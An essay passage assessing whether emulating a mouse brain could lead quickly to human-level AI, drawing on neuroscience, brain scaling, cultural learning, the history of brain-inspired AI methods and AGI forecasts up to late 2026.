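To reconcile the uniform cortex with the variety beneath it, Byrnes's *Two subsystems* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume and includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, which helps select actions. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

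He proposes that the Learning Subsystem "learns from scratch", meaning that its output is no more useful than chance until it has learned something. The Steering Subsystem works from birth. It contains circuits for innate reactions, such as one in the mouse's brainstem that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. It also directs what the Learning Subsystem learns by sending signals that work like the rewards programmers use to train an AI.

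Steering circuits can change with experience too, but usually in a narrow way. A mouse that keeps winning fights becomes more aggressive because its hypothalamus changes. Byrnes compares this change to a counter in a computer program. A bigger learning network might make the mouse smarter, but a bigger counter wouldn't.

Many of Zador's examples are compatible with this division. A newborn colt could walk using circuits below the cortex. Some innate behaviour could also involve learning. Byrnes imagines a bird that inherits the ability to recognise a good song but has to learn to sing it by trial and error. A deer mouse might similarly inherit a preference for a certain kind of tunnel and learn how to dig it.

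Zador and Byrnes disagree more about what the learning circuits contain at birth. Rat pups form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, and Zador takes this as evidence of an innate scaffold. Byrnes counts the hippocampus among the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. He could answer that its architecture is innate, or that the pups had already been learning in the nest. Even a newborn may have learned something in the womb, which makes Byrnes's hypothesis hard to test.

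A brain could also learn from scratch without being simple. Byrnes acknowledges that his definition would allow 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex. He rejects this because he believes the cortex is uniform, so the case for premise 3 still depends on Mountcastle's hypothesis. Premise 3 is plausible but unproven if it covers only the cortex's learning algorithm, and almost certainly false if it covers everything in a mouse's brain.

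### Whether AI could do without the steering

Engineers who found a simple learning algorithm in a mouse's cortex would still have to specify what it should learn. Survival and reproduction would be poor training signals because an animal would get the result only after it had died or failed to mate. Animals instead evolved rewards for intermediate steps, such as eating, keeping warm, playing and exploring. Steering circuits also draw squirrels' attention to acorns and human babies' attention to faces and voices.

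An AI wouldn't need most of this, because programmers can write their own training signals. Asterisk leaves open whether language models, which developers don't train in this brain-like way, could reach true general intelligence. These models already learn a great deal by predicting text, without anything much like a hypothalamus. But the text comes from people whose instincts led them to talk, explore and explain things to one another. A brain-like program that had to learn from its own experience in a virtual world might need some of those instincts, or a good substitute.

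The Asterisk essay suggests that AI researchers still have the most to learn from neuroscience about the steering system. It says they have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored training signals much less. This would make premise 3 harder to defend, because the useful discoveries would lie in the part of the brain with the most special-purpose machinery.

Copying that machinery would be difficult because some of it has to work with ideas that people learn rather than inherit. A scientist may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, but no gene specifies what a colleague is. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict how the steering circuits will react, so that a thought about the colleague can set off an innate reaction. He expects people to have hundreds or thousands of these assessors. Fruit flies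 may have a simpler version, since about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send separate signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. But nobody has worked out the human system in detail.

How much of the brain's design an AI needs depends on what the AI is for. A program that solves equations could manage with a reward for correct answers. Engineers who wanted a program to care about people would have to supply that motive too, because a learning algorithm taken from the cortex wouldn't provide it. This is one reason the partial copy of a cortex that Bostrom describes might be clever without sharing human values.

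Researchers could use an emulated mouse to measure how much the steering contributes to learning. They could keep the cortex, replace the signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem with a few simple rewards, and see whether the mouse still learned a maze. They would also have to replace the brainstem signals that keep the cortex awake.

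## What changes between a mouse and a human

Even if researchers copied a mouse's brain and found that its cortex ran on a simple learning algorithm, a larger version might not produce a human mind. Premise 4, that the same principles produce human intelligence, is most plausible if evolution made people mainly by adding more of what small mammals already had.

### More of the same

Salamon and colleagues suggest a way to test this. If intelligence follows from simple principles, evolution should be able to produce a cleverer animal by adding copies of existing brain structures, much as engineers can speed up a parallel computer by adding circuits of the same design. If it depends on special tricks, extra tissue shouldn't help much. They cite evidence that brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species, all of which they take as support for simple principles.

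Robert Deaner and his colleagues found that some primate species consistently do better than others on a wide range of tests. In 2007 they compared this general ability with eight measures of brain size. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, whole-brain size predicted ability well, but measures that corrected for body size did not. For example, capuchin monkeys have much larger brains for their bodies than gorillas do, but gorillas do better on the tests.

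Van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues found something similar with a single test in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (2024). An experimenter hid a reward under one of three cups, and 421 primates from 41 species had to choose the right cup immediately or after a delay of 15 or 30 seconds. Species with larger brains chose correctly more often. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests, but it was much clearer in the 11 species with at least ten animals each. However, larger-brained species also did better when there was no delay, so they may have been paying more attention rather than remembering better.

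Brain size is hard to separate from the other traits of large primates. Body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size between primates, according to *Whatever you want*. Larger animals also tend to live longer, which gives them more time to benefit from learning.

Comparisons within a species would avoid much of this problem, but their results are mixed. Salamon and colleagues cite an analysis of human studies that found a correlation of about 0.33 between brain volume and test scores, so volume accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation. Herculano-Houzel points out that there was no significant correlation within families. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* reports that guppies from lines with larger brains and more neurons did better on tests, but that researchers found no such effect of neuron number in laboratory mice.

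### A large primate, not a large rodent

The best evidence that the human brain is a scaled-up version of smaller brains comes from counting neurons. A primate brain of 1.5 kilograms should have about 93 billion neurons, based on how brain mass relates to neuron number in other primates. The human brain has 86 billion, so in this respect it is a very large but ordinary primate brain.

When one rodent species has ten times as many neurons as another, its brain is about 35 times heavier, because its neurons are also larger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times heavier. At the rodent rate, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms, almost four times as much as a blue whale's brain.

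This helps explain why a capuchin monkey seems much cleverer than a capybara, a giant rodent with a larger brain. The capuchin's brain weighs 52 grams and has 3.7 billion neurons, while the capybara's weighs 75 grams and has 1.6 billion. It may also help explain why humans seem cleverer than elephants, whose brains are larger than ours. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but all except about 6 billion were in the cerebellum. The human cortex alone has 16 billion.

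An emulated mouse brain has no weight and doesn't have to fit in a skull, so engineers could give it 86 billion neurons. But they would have to decide how large to make the neurons, including their branches and synapses. If they added neurons of the original size, they would be scaling a rodent brain the way primate brains scale. No known animal has a brain built this way, so we don't know whether it would work. Large rodents may need their larger neurons, for example to send signals further.

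Judging by neuron counts, a monkey's brain is therefore a better one to enlarge than a mouse's. An owl monkey has about 1.5 billion neurons, so engineers would need slightly fewer than six doublings to reach the human number, compared with ten from a mouse. But they would first have to copy a brain with about 21 times as many neurons as a mouse's.

Even among primates, evolution enlarged some parts of the cortex more than others. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) cites measurements showing that the primary visual area, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, is about twice as large in people as in macaques. The visual areas that process those signals further are about seven times as large, and they also contribute to attention, working memory and handling numbers. Engineers would therefore have to get the proportions right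 within the cortex as well as between the cortex and the rest of the brain.

### Crows, octopuses and apes

Salamon and colleagues, like Shulman, think complex learning is relatively easy to evolve, because it arose separately in octopuses, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. They add that nervous systems might be extremely unlikely to evolve, though that wouldn't matter to a project that already had a mouse brain to work from.

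Crows and parrots also fit the idea that neuron numbers matter, because birds' neurons are tightly packed. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams but has about 2 billion neurons, more than a capybara's. Birds don't have a six-layered cortex, so if ravens and apes solve similar problems, the principles behind their abilities may be quite general, and a mouse's brain might use them too.

Barton and Barrett dispute the first step of this argument. They accept that distantly related animals can behave in similarly intelligent ways, but they don't think this shows that the animals' mental processes are similar. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring. In their view, an animal's thinking depends on how it senses and moves, so researchers can't treat intelligence as a single quantity that brains have in different amounts.

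One of their examples is a sleight-of-hand experiment in which a person seems to take a piece of food with a hidden thumb but leaves it in the other hand. Monkeys with opposable thumbs tended to be fooled, but marmosets, which don't have them, mostly were not. The monkeys' expectations seem to have depended on what their own hands could do. An enlarged mouse brain in a mouse's body might likewise be slow to understand tools, however many neurons it had.

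Salamon and colleagues suggest another way general ability might depend on particular skills. People are very good at seeing and finding their way but poor at long mental arithmetic, which their ancestors never needed. They seem to handle abstract ideas partly by reusing older abilities, as when someone pictures numbers along a line. Salamon and colleagues infer that specific abilities evolve more easily than general thinking, and that many different sets of specific abilities can approximate it. This is encouraging for premise 4, because a mouse also has abilities to reuse. But its best ones involve smell and whiskers, and nobody knows how much those would help with algebra.

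### New genes and different cells

The human neocortex, which makes up nearly all of our cortex, is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* describes two genes that may have contributed to this difference. Geneticists have linked the growth of the frontal cortex to at least five gene families found only in people or other apes. Most of the new human genes began as incomplete copies of older ones, according to *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*.

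Several of these genes mainly enlarge the cortex. The NOTCH2NL genes keep the cells that make cortical neurons renewing themselves for longer, so they can make more neurons in total. Another gene, ARHGAP11B, makes such cells multiply. It arose about 5 million years ago, according to *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes*. When Xing and colleagues gave it to mice in 2021, the mice grew a larger cortex and did better on a test of flexible memory.

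A new gene can add more of something old, so the human-specific genes that critics of premise 4 sometimes cite are not necessarily evidence that people have something new. The experiment with ARHGAP11B suggests that a mouse's brain can use some extra cortex without a redesign. But the enlargement was far less than a thousandfold, so the experiment provides little evidence about a change of that size. Egyes and Gokhman (2026) also write in *Duplicate, diversify, repeat* that the genetic changes behind the expansion of the human cortex "remain poorly understood".

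A comparison of cell types gives premise 4 moderate support. In *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex*, Hodge, Bakken and colleagues (2019) sorted cells by their active genes and matched most human types to mouse types. But the matched types differed in their shape, their gene activity, how common they were and which layers they occupied.

Some of these differences may affect learning. *Identification of visual cortex cell types and species differences* compares 15 sets of genes in people, macaques and mice, and finds that people are more similar to macaques than to mice in 14 of them. The largest differences were in genes involved in plasticity, connections between neurons, and chemicals that adjust whole circuits. For example, the activity of serotonin receptor genes in excitatory neurons had a correlation of 0.67 between people and macaques, but only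 0.06 between people and mice.

If human synapses change by different rules, an enlarged mouse brain might learn badly. But differences in gene activity don't necessarily mean differences in computation, so researchers would have to measure how synapses change in both species under the same conditions.

### A long childhood

A mouse reaches adulthood in about two months and a person in about eighteen years. Connections in parts of the human cortex keep maturing into the twenties. The gene SRGAP2C, another incomplete copy, makes synapses mature more slowly and increases their number. Some of the slowness seems to come from the neurons themselves. When Linaro and colleagues transplanted human cortical neurons into newborn mice in 2019, the neurons kept maturing for many months, although the surrounding mouse neurons had finished within weeks.

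Experience changes young brains most easily. What a mouse sees affects its visual cortex most during a period of a couple of weeks, while in children this period lasts for years. If engineers enlarged a mouse's brain but kept its developmental timetable, much of the brain might settle into its adult form before anyone had taught it anything difficult. They could slow the timetable in software, but it probably depends on many processes, and slowing only some of them could disrupt development.

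### Knowledge that nobody worked out alone

Comparisons between people and animals usually involve people who have learned a language, gone to school and inherited many tools. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that this inheritance explains much of what people can do. On his account, individuals are not clever enough to work out alone how to survive in most places where people live. They copy others, make occasional improvements and pass on the result, until a community knows far more than any one member could have discovered.

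He illustrates this with stranded European explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers learned that the locals ate a fern called nardoo, but not how to prepare it safely. They ate plenty of it but grew steadily weaker, probably because badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

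In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave similar tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at judging space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning a solution by watching someone demonstrate it. Critics replied that the comparison was unfair because the apes, unlike the children, had to learn from a member of another species.

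If Henrich is right, the large gap between what people and chimpanzees have achieved doesn't require an equally large gap between their brains. People with brains much like ours have lived for perhaps 200,000 years, and for more than nine tenths of that time nobody farmed. This also weakens Byrnes and Yudkowsky's argument that one brain design produced everything from handaxes to nuclear reactors, because the people who built reactors had also learned from thousands of years of other people's work.

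Salamon and colleagues count some of this accumulated knowledge as special tricks, such as Arabic numerals. Someone who learns them can multiply large numbers on paper without being any cleverer than a Roman who had only Roman numerals.

But culture can't be the whole explanation, because other animals don't absorb it. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki at home, much like a child. After years of training she could say about four words. Henrich accepts that human brains are special. He thinks that once useful knowledge began to accumulate, natural selection favoured those who were best at learning it. Steven Pinker gives more weight to people's ability to reason about causes, together with language and cooperation. Copying alone doesn't explain where improvements come from, so a full explanation probably needs both accounts.

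A larger brain might have been enough to start the process. Herculano-Houzel suggests that extra neurons could have a much greater effect once a brain passes some critical point. If one such point is where animals can copy each other accurately enough for knowledge to build up, a modest enlargement could have had enormous consequences. This would fit premise 4 well, but it's speculative.

### An enlarged mouse without a library

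Suppose premise 4 is true and engineers build a mouse-type brain with 86 billion neurons that can learn whatever a person can. If it lived alone in a simulated cage, it would have nobody to learn from. It might become an unusually resourceful animal, but it wouldn't know any arithmetic, and we would have no reason to expect it to invent much. Most people would not call it human-level AGI.

The engineers could run thousands of copies together and wait for them to develop a culture. People took 200,000 years to do this, so copies running at five times real speed would need 40,000 years if they developed at the same pace. Teaching them human culture would be quicker, but they would need some substitute for the steering circuits that draw children's attention to faces and voices, or they might ignore their teachers.

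AI companies have avoided this problem by training language models directly on human text. A model starts with the written results of culture and doesn't need a childhood, a family or any interest in faces. The fluency of these models shows that a system without a human brain can acquire language from enough examples. That makes it more plausible that an enlarged mouse cortex could too, although the models don't use a mouse's learning algorithm. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while the largest models train on trillions. This difference suggests that children have some other advantage, which could be inherited machinery or just seeing and handling the things people talk about.

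### What no mouse could show

An emulated mouse would never learn a language, however thoroughly researchers studied it. Mice sing at pitches too high for people to hear, but they seem to inherit their songs. In 2011 Kikusui and colleagues had mice of one strain raise pups of another, and the adopted males still grew up to sing like their own strain. Parrots and songbirds learn sounds by imitation, so researchers might learn more about how speech begins from an emulated finch.

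Adding human parts to the emulation would help only if researchers knew which parts to add. People with a damaged copy of the FOXP2 gene have severe trouble speaking, so it was an obvious candidate. Mice given the human version learned some tasks faster but came no closer to talking.

Language also involves much more than producing sounds. A speaker combines words by rules, talks about things that aren't there and keeps track of what the listener already knows. Linguists disagree about whether people do this with a special mechanism or with general learning. From the late 1970s, new schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together, and within a few years the children created a sign language with a grammar that none of their teachers had taught them. This shows how much children contribute to language, but not whether they do it with a special mechanism or with more of something that mice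 also have.

The only way to settle this with a mouse would be to enlarge the copy and try to raise it among people. If it learned to talk, premise 4 would be true. If it didn't, researchers would have to work out whether it lacked a mechanism or whether they had connected the extra neurons or raised it badly.

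## What brain science has given AI, and what AI has done without it

Even if scientists found a few general principles in a mouse's brain and had good reason to think people share them, engineers would still have to turn those principles into human-level AI. Premise 5 is that they could do this quickly. AI researchers have borrowed ideas from brain science for more than eighty years, so we have some history to judge this premise by.

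Brain science's first contribution to AI was the neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron that adds up its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. They showed that networks of such neurons could perform logical calculations, and today's neural networks descend from theirs. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, their paper was also the only work that John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for a digital computer. Their model was enough to start a successful technology, even though it was a crude and badly wrong account of real brains. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the account was "complete rubbish", because nervous systems aren't wired like that.

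### From a cat's visual cortex to a photograph contest

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. *The life of the cortical column* describes how the neurons stayed silent when the cats saw spots of light. After several hours with one cell, the researchers were inserting a glass slide with a black dot into their projector when the cell fired "like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint moving line cast by the edge of the slide. They later found "simple" cells, which respond to a line at a certain angle in a certain place, and "complex" cells, which respond to the line anywhere within a small area. They proposed that the cortex combines simple features into more complicated ones in stages.

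In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this scheme into a program called the neocognitron. One layer of artificial cells detected a feature at any position in an image. Cells in the next layer responded if any of several neighbouring cells in the first had detected it, so the program could recognise a shape even when its position changed. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits. It was the first practical convolutional network (the ConvNet in Byrnes's comparison). In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a much larger one in an annual contest to name the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up, and most of the field soon switched to convolutional networks.

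The neocognitron came 21 years after Hubel and Wiesel's first paper, and the breakthrough came 32 years after that. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that the delay might be due to a shortage of people trained in both neuroscience and AI. That could explain some of the first 21 years. But Krizhevsky's team needed 1.2 million labelled photographs and two fast gaming GPUs, and nobody had either in 1989, however much neuroscience they knew.

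The delay therefore probably overstates how long engineers would need today, since AI companies already have far more data and computing power.

It's also unclear how much of the neuroscience the engineers used. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, went back to Hubel and Wiesel's original data. A convolutional network uses copies of the same detector all over the image. If a detector has 25 adjustable weights and is applied at 10,000 positions, the network learns 25 numbers instead of 250,000. But the cells in Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper were not copies of each other. The areas they responded to varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Some cells responded to one eye and some to both.

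Convolutional networks contradicted the biology from the start by applying the same filters across the whole image, whereas the visual cortex's filters vary from place to place. Gershman points out that this difference was of great practical value because it left the networks much less to learn. An exact emulation of a cat's visual cortex would have included the variation, and it wouldn't have shown engineers that they would do better without it.

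### Reinforcement learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning, the method behind OpenAI's hide-and-seek players, has a different history. One of its central algorithms is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton published in 1988 after years of work with Andrew Barto. A program using it constantly predicts how much reward is coming and corrects itself whenever its prediction changes. In the simplest version:

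error = reward received now + new prediction − previous prediction

Suppose a bell always comes a few seconds before some juice, and the juice is worth 1. At first the learner expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After many repetitions, the bell makes the learner predict 1. The error when the bell rings is then 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because the learner didn't expect the bell. The error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

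In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much this way. The neurons fired in bursts when the monkeys got juice unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal meant juice was coming, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and they paused if the juice didn't arrive. This is one of the best matches found between an algorithm and a brain.

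Zador and colleagues write that reinforcement learning drew directly on insights into animal behaviour and neural activity. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* describes influence in both directions: psychology and neuroscience helped to found reinforcement learning, and its algorithms then changed scientists' view of dopamine. Gershman thinks the claim that psychology and neuroscience helped to found the field is weak. He compares two papers by Sutton and Barto, from 1981 and 1990, on how animals learn to associate signals with rewards. Both rely on largely the same experiments, but only the second uses temporal-difference learning, because by then Sutton and Barto had worked out what problem a learner has to solve. If the data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, they should have found it by 1981.

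He seems right about the neurons, since the dopamine recordings came nine years after the algorithm. Psychologists' experiments did help define the problem, but they didn't involve looking inside a brain.

This matters for premise 2 as well as premise 5. With an emulated mouse in 1980, researchers could have recorded every dopamine neuron in any situation, and they might still have taken the bursts for a simple sign of pleasure. Gershman argues that neuroscientists usually recognise a principle because someone in another field has already invented it. His examples are information theory, which came from engineering, and the physics behind models of memory. He therefore recommends looking for algorithms that engineers invent and neuroscientists later find in the brain, since such a match is a fairly good sign that the algorithm is on the right track. An emulated mouse would be well suited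 to this more modest use, because researchers could check many candidate algorithms against it.

### How fast the transformer grew

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. It splits a text into short pieces. In each of its many layers, it calculates how relevant each piece is to the others and uses the results to update its representation of every piece.

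Before the transformer, recurrent networks seemed the best way to handle language. They read one word at a time and carry a memory forward, as a brain presumably does. The Transmitter describes the transformer as a turn away from brains. The transformer doesn't track time internally, so programmers have to label each piece of text with its position. Its central step, called attention, multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward for neurons. Zador and colleagues say that attention in AI was loosely inspired by attention in the brain, but according to The Transmitter, the two have little in common except the name.

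Engineers enlarged the transformer very quickly. The largest version in the 2017 paper had about 213 million parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020:

175,000,000,000 ÷ 213,000,000 ≈ 820

That is nearly ten doublings in three years, about as many as separate a mouse's brain from a person's. ChatGPT came out in 2022, five years after the original paper.

The evidence is stronger for one part of Premise 5 than for the other. Engineers can clearly scale up an algorithm quickly once it works, but they have been much slower at turning discoveries about the brain into algorithms. The transformer also suits GPUs because it can process all the words of a training text at once, whereas a recurrent network has to process them one at a time. A brain's algorithm might lack this advantage. If it depended on precisely timed signals between neurons, it might run badly on the hardware that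 companies own.

### Whether AI still needs neuroscience

Zador and colleagues' paper is the best-known argument that it does. Its 27 authors include LeCun, Jeff Hawkins and Konrad Kording, a co-author of the computer chip study. They propose an "embodied Turing test", named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation. An artificial animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from that of a living one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump between trees.

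Zador and colleagues chose animals because they think most of intelligence lies in sensing and moving, which evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on. They quote Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick". If so, engineers who matched a mouse's abilities would have done most of the work of building human-level AI, and the remaining step would be considerably smaller. This is close to the argument from a small brain, but Zador and colleagues want to train artificial animals with the help of neural data, and don't depend on copying any particular brain.

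The paper came out shortly before ChatGPT, and AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order. Programs now write software and prove theorems, but none can build a dam as a beaver does. The paper could still be right that robots need neuroscience. But human-level AGI, as defined here, requires only intellectual work, so a system could qualify without physical skills such as climbing.

Others expect the new brain data to help AI. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories argues that researchers could once justify almost any theory of cognition because they knew so little about the brain. He thinks that complete connectomes and better recordings will let them discard the bad theories, and that true brain-inspired algorithms are "right around the corner". He doesn't say which algorithms he means.

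Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, makes a more specific case. He lists three respects in which brains are still far ahead:

- A large language model trains on about ten trillion words, 100,000 times as many as a person encounters.
- A brain runs on 20 watts, while training a language model can take tens of megawatts, about a million times as much.
- Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make an AI misidentify it completely.

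Comparing power overstates the difference, because it sets one running brain against the training of a model that millions of people will use. It's fairer to compare the energy needed to produce each. A brain running at 20 watts for 18 years uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours. Zador and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 300 times as much, though later models have needed far more. Ganguli also attributes much of the gap to digital chips, which use energy to make every step fast and reliable. Better chips could reduce the gap without changing the learning algorithm.

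Gershman doubts that such gaps are a reason to start from the brain. He argues that the strongest constraints on an algorithm come from the problem it has to solve, since engineers are paid to solve problems, not to explain brains. He once told the directors of Harvard's Kempner Institute that if they really wanted brain-inspired AI, they should limit its computers to the power of a light bulb, but they didn't do so. He accepts that brains can help guide engineers who care about something brains are good at, such as saving energy. The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou similarly thinks, in *Inspired, but not mimicking*, that neuroscience can suggest which problems to tackle, but that researchers usually need mathematics and engineering to work out how.

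### A brain-inspired model taken apart

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a much-discussed program that provides a small test of this disagreement. The program is a neural network based on three features of the brain: the brain's areas form a hierarchy, the higher areas work more slowly than the lower ones, and signals loop back so that the brain can refine its first answer. In the program, a fast module takes several steps on the details of a problem, then a slow module updates the overall plan once, and the fast module starts again from the new plan.

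The model has only 27 million parameters. Wang and colleagues tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid being transformed, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The model got 40.3% right, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, a far larger model from OpenAI.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested the model and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on puzzles that weren't public, which is still impressive for its size. When the foundation replaced the model's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the transformer came within about five percentage points of the original without any tuning. Even that difference may not be due to the brain-inspired design, because the original model used more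 computation.

An outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for revision mattered much more. Allowing one revision during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Much of the rest came from training on the test puzzles' own worked examples. When ARC Prize trained the model on only those examples, leaving out the other 560 tasks, the model still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version.

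Two other papers simplified the design further. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and doubled the layers of the fast one. On Sudoku puzzles, the simplified model did as well as the original or slightly better, in less than half the time. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the biological justification altogether and used one tiny network, with 7 million parameters, that revises its own answers. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *Less is More* won first prize for a paper in the benchmark's annual competition, according to the competition's report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

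The original model learns only from the last step of each module, which Wang and colleagues consider more biologically plausible than tracing errors back through a long calculation. Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped this shortcut and traced errors back through a full round of steps. Her model then solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 56.5% when it used the shortcut.

Wang and colleagues could reply that the outer loop is also brain-inspired, since they compare it to rhythms that control when the brain learns. But an earlier AI design, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar loop. A better arrangement of fast and slow states might also help. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) added an intermediate state to three such models. Trained on only one GPU, hardly any version solved any puzzles, so the experiment doesn't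 settle whether a better arrangement would help.

All this counts more against loose analogies with the brain than against neuroscience in general. Wang and colleagues borrowed a broad description of the cortex rather than a measured rule for how its synapses change.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

General-purpose models from the large AI companies have since solved nearly all of the same puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. In March 2026 the foundation released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by exploring it. People can solve every environment, but the best AI score at release was 0.5%. In September OpenAI's newest public model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

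AI can also complete much longer tasks on its own than before. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was under four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its tasks too short to measure anything beyond 16 hours reliably.

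But this is probably not yet human-level AGI by the definition used here. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

None of these systems came from an emulated brain. Brain science contributed the general idea of a network of simple units that learns by changing its connections, and it contributed something to reinforcement learning. Almost everything since has come from engineering. So AI can advance very far without detailed knowledge of how any brain works, and anyone who thinks it can't reach human level that way needs to explain what is missing.

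### Whether brains have a better algorithm

Byrnes thinks intelligence has a simple core that language models lack. The success of language models doesn't refute him, because two different algorithms can reach the same ability with very different amounts of resources. The best evidence for his view is Ganguli's comparison of how many words people and language models learn from.

Seeing and handling things probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Children born blind also learn to speak, and Ganguli doubts that watching more videos would have helped anyone discover quantum mechanics. Evolution could have done some of the learning in advance, with genes passing on good learning rules and useful rewards, but the genome is far too small to replace the missing text. At six bytes per word, ten trillion words take up 60 terabytes, about 80,000 times what the human genome can hold.

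The gap still might not be due to a better learning algorithm. A language model learns dozens of languages and more facts than any person knows, so its task is different from a person's. Ganguli also points out that people teach children in a sensible order, and children choose many of their own experiments. Nobody could teach a child by reading out random sentences from the internet and asking for the next word. If teaching explains most of the gap, AI companies could copy it without copying the brain.

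Neuroscientists also know too little to rule out a better algorithm. Gershman notes that even recent models predict activity in the visual cortex, the most studied part of the cortex, only slightly better than an untrained network does. He thinks there may still be interesting things to discover there, but that recording more activity won't be enough to find them. If a better algorithm exists, engineers might find it by thinking about the problem, as Sutton found temporal-difference learning, and learn only afterwards that mouse brains already use it.

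### Which would come first

Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s if things go well, and possibly in the 2040s. Forecasts for AGI vary much more, partly because forecasters define it differently.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has one of the faster forecasts. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the typical estimate in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years, counted from 2025, is 2030 to 2050.

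The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives some of the longest timelines to AGI. The median forecast was 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, who have good records on other questions. Both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The definition is strict, since AI would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmarks.

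| Forecast | Date |
|---|---|
| AI that builds its successor unaided (Clark) | about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| "Weakly general" AI (Metaculus) | August 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | October 2032 |
| AGI (Byrnes) | 2030–2050 |
| First convincing mouse emulation (Schons) | 2030s, or possibly the 2040s |
| AGI, strict definition (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |

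A mouse emulation would be only the first step. Suppose researchers finished one in 2035 and then took only five years to find its learning algorithm, which would be fast. Enlarging the brain and giving it an upbringing might take another five to ten years, on the earlier rough estimate. Human-level AI would then not arrive until sometime between 2045 and 2050, even if all five premises were true.

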